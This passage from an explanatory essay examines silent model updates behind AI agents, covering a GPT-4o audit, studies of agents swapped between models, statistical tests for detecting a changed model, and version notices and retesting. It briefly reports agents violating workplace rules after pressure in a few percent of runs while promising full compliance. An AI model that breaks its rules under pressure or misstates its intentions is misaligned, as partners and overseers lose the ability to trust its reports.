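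In May 2026 the effect averaged 1.176 over eight runs and was at least 0.74 in each. In June Liu repeated the protocol with the same dated model identifier, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and the effect was exactly 0 in all eight runs. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Liu calls a silent model update the "only plausible explanation", but there are other plausible explanations.

Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, which could have sent the requests to a different model or altered them on the way. On 27 June the effect returned, averaging 1.254 over five runs through a second reseller. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, the second reseller's customers should have been affected too, unless OpenAI had already reversed the change. (The paper lists a run through the second reseller as a completed test of the official API, but its section on limitations states that nobody attempted such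 a test.)

The zeros are suspicious because an effect of exactly 0 requires two separately trained sets of strategy weights to match perfectly, which is unlikely given that the model picked its strategies at random. A fault that stopped GPT-4o's verdicts from registering would produce this result by leaving every weight at its starting value. An undisclosed change of model matters as much to a customer whether the reseller or OpenAI made it, but a recording fault would not be a change of model. The audit shows that a dated model name did not guarantee a repeatable result, but it does not establish the cause.

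### The same memory on a different model

When a firm changes models deliberately, it usually gives the new model the old agent's instructions and memories and expects the same behaviour. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this expectation in 5,760 runs with three open models. Every model received the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. Each model then stated how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, chose an action in a workplace scenario, and faced an objection to its choice.

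After the objection, Gemma complied with the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Replacing Gemma with GLM lowered compliance by 3.3 percentage points and more than doubled the rate of violations, while restarting the same model changed compliance by less than one point. The evidence for the 2.5-point gap between Gemma and DeepSeek is weak, because the confidence interval started at 0.1 and the researchers did not correct for testing several pairs. The gap between DeepSeek and GLM could be due to chance.

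All three models promised strong compliance in every run, so their promises did not predict the differences. A partner may likewise learn little by asking an updated agent whether it still intends to honour an arrangement. Kang and colleagues also tried telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its values had not, which had no significant effect. The shared description and memories themselves raised compliance by 5.8 points in Gemma and had no clear effect on the other two models.

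Those memories were short and written by the researchers. A long record of an agent's own actions may carry over more of its behaviour. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped models partway through series of shopping, travel-planning and search tasks. When a large Qwen model was given a smaller one's history from the shopping tasks, it mentioned the budget and verified its work almost as rarely as the smaller model had. Summarising the history before passing it on weakened this effect.

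A silent update could therefore be hard to notice at first and later look like drift, as the new model's actions fill the record or the system compresses the older part of it. This is a conjecture, since neither study gave the agent a partner with interests of its own.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives much more alarming figures for teams of language-model agents, including a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. All of its figures come from simulated workflows and projections. The simulated agents also drift without any update, so the figures don't show how much damage an update would do.

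### Testing for a different model

Someone with access to an API can test whether it still serves the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of replies to the same prompts, one from the API and one from a trusted reference. The reference can be a downloaded copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date.

The test first counts the positions at which two replies contain the same character. If k is that count, y and y′ are reference replies, and z and z′ are API replies, the distance between the two sources is

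E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where E is the average over pairs of replies to the same prompt. If both sources serve the same model, replies match across sources as often as within them, and the distance is zero.

Suppose the prompt describes a late shipment and each reply is a single word, "deliver" or "withhold", with k equal to 1 if two replies match and 0 otherwise. The reference answers "deliver" 90% of the time and the API 60%. Two reference replies match with probability 0.82, two API replies with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.58. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

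The distance between real samples is never exactly zero, so the tester shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates it. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance as large as the real one, the test reports a difference. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting altered models, such as ones run at reduced numerical precision. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models.

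A model flagged as changed may still make the same decisions. On a coding task, differences in output explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps between endpoints. A test built on encyclopedia passages could also miss a change in how a model reacts to late shipments.

Repeating the test every hour is expensive, so later researchers looked for cheaper ways to detect changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) searches for prompts where a model gives two possible next tokens nearly equal probability, so that even a slight change to the model alters how often each one appears. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest method that uses only the model's output.

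All these methods let the tester choose the prompts and repeat them in fresh conversations, but a partner can do neither. Firm A's agent sees one action a week from B's agent, each after a different history, and has no copy of the earlier version for comparison. It also sees only the agent's overall behaviour, so it may not be able to tell whether the model, the prompt or a tool has changed.

In the example, A's agent gets no evidence until a shipment is late, which takes about ten weeks on average. If A's timber is late, the old version of B's agent would miss its next shipment only 5% of the time, because of its carrier, while the new version always withholds it. One missed shipment therefore multiplies the odds of an update by 20, and a second, two weeks later, brings the factor to 400. A CUSUM detector could raise the alarm at that point, but only if its designer had known both policies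 in advance. A tester with access to B's agent could describe a late shipment to it 250 times in an afternoon.

### From a changed model to lost cooperation

No published experiment appears to have silently changed the model behind one of several cooperating agents, left its memory intact, and measured whether the agents kept cooperating. The closest is Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), which replaced one member of an established pair without notice and under the same name, but gave the replacement no memory of the relationship.

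*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six teams of mixed models with teams of copies of one model. All six mixed teams coordinated worse, though most did better at the basic tasks. The model behind a partner therefore seems to matter for coordination. This is only indirect evidence about silent updates, because the teams were mixed from the start and no agent had to cope with a change.

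In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider replacing one model in a team that solves problems together. They first train the replacement to act much like its predecessor in situations the team already encounters. Their mathematical guarantee covers the team's later training, and they note that replacing the model may still lower performance. The team members share one goal, so none has a reason to retaliate.

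The claim that silent updates can end cooperation is therefore an inference. Undisclosed changes happen, a change of model can alter an agent's decisions, and the earlier experiments show that a partner's change of policy can end cooperation. How often all three happen together is unknown. Many updates will not change the reactions that matter for cooperation, and some will make an agent more forgiving.

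A direct test would let two agents establish cooperation and then change the model behind one of them, keeping its name, prompt and memory. One control group would restart the same model instead of changing it. A second would play with the new model from the beginning, to separate the effect of the change from that of a less cooperative partner. A third would be told of the change when it happened, which would show how much of the loss of cooperation a notice could prevent.

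### Notices, pinned versions and retesting

*Pinning* means calling one named snapshot instead of an alias. It prevents the most common surprise, an alias moving to a newer model. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, goes further by identifying each version with a code calculated from its contents. Neither method prevents changes to the prompts and tools that firm B adds. Pins also expire when the provider retires a snapshot, and a firm that has skipped several versions then gets all their changes at once. Above all, firm A can't pin the model behind firm B's agent.

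In the purchasing example, if a *version notice* reached A's firm, the firm could make its own agent forgive single misses. With one of the two agents forgiving again, the arrangement would again last about 1,100 weeks on average. Abraham and Bucknall propose mandatory disclosure whenever a provider changes a component such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the available tools. They also propose that measured changes in behaviour should require updated documentation, and large changes in capability a full re-evaluation. These duties would inform the public and regulators, so agents would still need a way to tell each other which components they use.

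A notice that something has changed doesn't reveal how the agent will now behave. If notices arrive every week, partners will either ignore them or keep relearning a policy that has stayed the same. A partner could also misuse them, for example by blaming a deliberate defection on an update and asking for a fresh start. A firm may also have good reason to keep its model secret, since a rival could otherwise practise exploiting a copy.

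*Retesting* shows what the agent now does, which is what matters to a partner. Kang and colleagues recommend testing an agent's actions under realistic pressure before each change of model. A firm would need about 620 independent runs on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between Gemma and GLM. A complete reversal in how an agent reacts to a late shipment would show up in a handful of runs. It therefore makes sense to test the few reactions an arrangement depends on and share the results with the partner.

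A firm still has to know when to retest. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a system that regularly asks the provider's API for the model version and changes an agent's approval status when the version changes. If an agent then fails validation, the system blocks every agent that relies on it. They tested the design only in a simulation of 17 agents. The system would miss a model change if the provider kept the same version number. Scheduled tests would cover that gap, but outsiders may have trouble running them because six of the nine providers in the scorecard have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

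Firm A can also run a small test by holding back one shipment. If B's agent still forgives single misses, its next shipment has a 95% chance of arriving on time. If that shipment doesn't arrive, A's agent should keep delivering while it investigates, because withholding another shipment in response would start the cycle of retaliation that the test was meant to prevent.
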